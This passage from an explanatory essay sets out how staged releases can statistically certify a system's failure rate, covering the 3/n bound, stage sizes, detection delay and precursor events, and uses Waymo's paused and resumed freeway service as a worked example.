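Taxis can supply many usable tests because their labels are unusually good. American rules require operators to report every crash in which someone alleges an injury or an airbag deploys, and the cars' own sensors record collisions. The surgical system and the emergency shutdown may well have accurate labels too, but they have too few uses, so a limit of one in a million would have to rest mainly on simulation, proofs or physical arguments.

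### What a staged release can certify

A developer can use the early part of a deployment as a test for the rest. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot studies before widespread use, along with regulations that would change as evidence came in.

Suppose the developer releases a system in stages, detects every failure and stops at the first one. After n clean uses, the developer can certify a failure rate of at most about 3.0/n at δ = 0.05. The developer can issue a new certificate after every stage without correcting for repeated looks at the data. If the true failure rate is p, every certificate issued before about 3.0/p uses is true. A false certificate can be issued only if there are no failures in those first 3.0/p or so uses, which has a probability of at most 5%.

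Each certificate also limits the risk of the next stage. If that stage adds N uses, a system within the certified limit has at most 3.0N/n expected failures. A developer who doubles the total number of uses at each stage can therefore go from 3,000 uses to three million in ten stages, with up to three expected failures in each. To keep the expected number to at most 0.3, each stage can add only a tenth to the total, and the same expansion takes 73 stages. With a limit of 0.03, it takes almost 700.

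Because the developer stops at the first failure, the harm is that failure plus any others that occur before someone notices it. The delay in noticing can matter more than the stages. If a service handles a million uses an hour and takes a day to detect a failure, a system that fails once in a million uses will cause about 24 more failures that day.

Whether this is acceptable depends on how bad a single failure is. Whatever α is, a system exactly at the limit is expected to fail about three times in the number of uses needed to certify it. If a failure means a rude reply or a dented bumper, a society may accept those failures in return for the evidence. If one failure could kill thousands of people, the failure that ends the release is the event the certificate was supposed to prevent.

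The developer can watch for milder events that precede severe failures, as the Californian regulator did when it acted on cars entering a closed road. Such events can justify stopping a release early. They can also support a certificate if the severe failure can't happen without them, because the severe failure is then no more frequent than the milder events. But this certifies a rate of at most one accident per million uses only if the milder event is itself that rare, or if the developer has a valid upper bound on how often it leads to an accident.

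Waymo's freeway service shows how a staged release works. After years of driving on freeways, Waymo began offering freeway trips to passengers in California in November 2025. It paused them in May 2026 after incidents in construction zones, made corrections, and gradually brought the trips back from late July. That November, cars entered a construction zone again, and Waymo again withdrew its driverless cars from freeways across the country, but continued testing there with specialists behind the wheel.

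After each correction, the failure-free record must restart for any behaviour the correction could affect. At half a million rides a week, certifying a failure rate below one in a million rides takes six weeks without relevant software changes. If the fleet drives five million miles a week, certifying a death rate no higher than that of human drivers takes 55 weeks, even if nobody dies. A developer who updates the software every month therefore can't complete either certificate for any one version unless evidence from earlier versions carries over.
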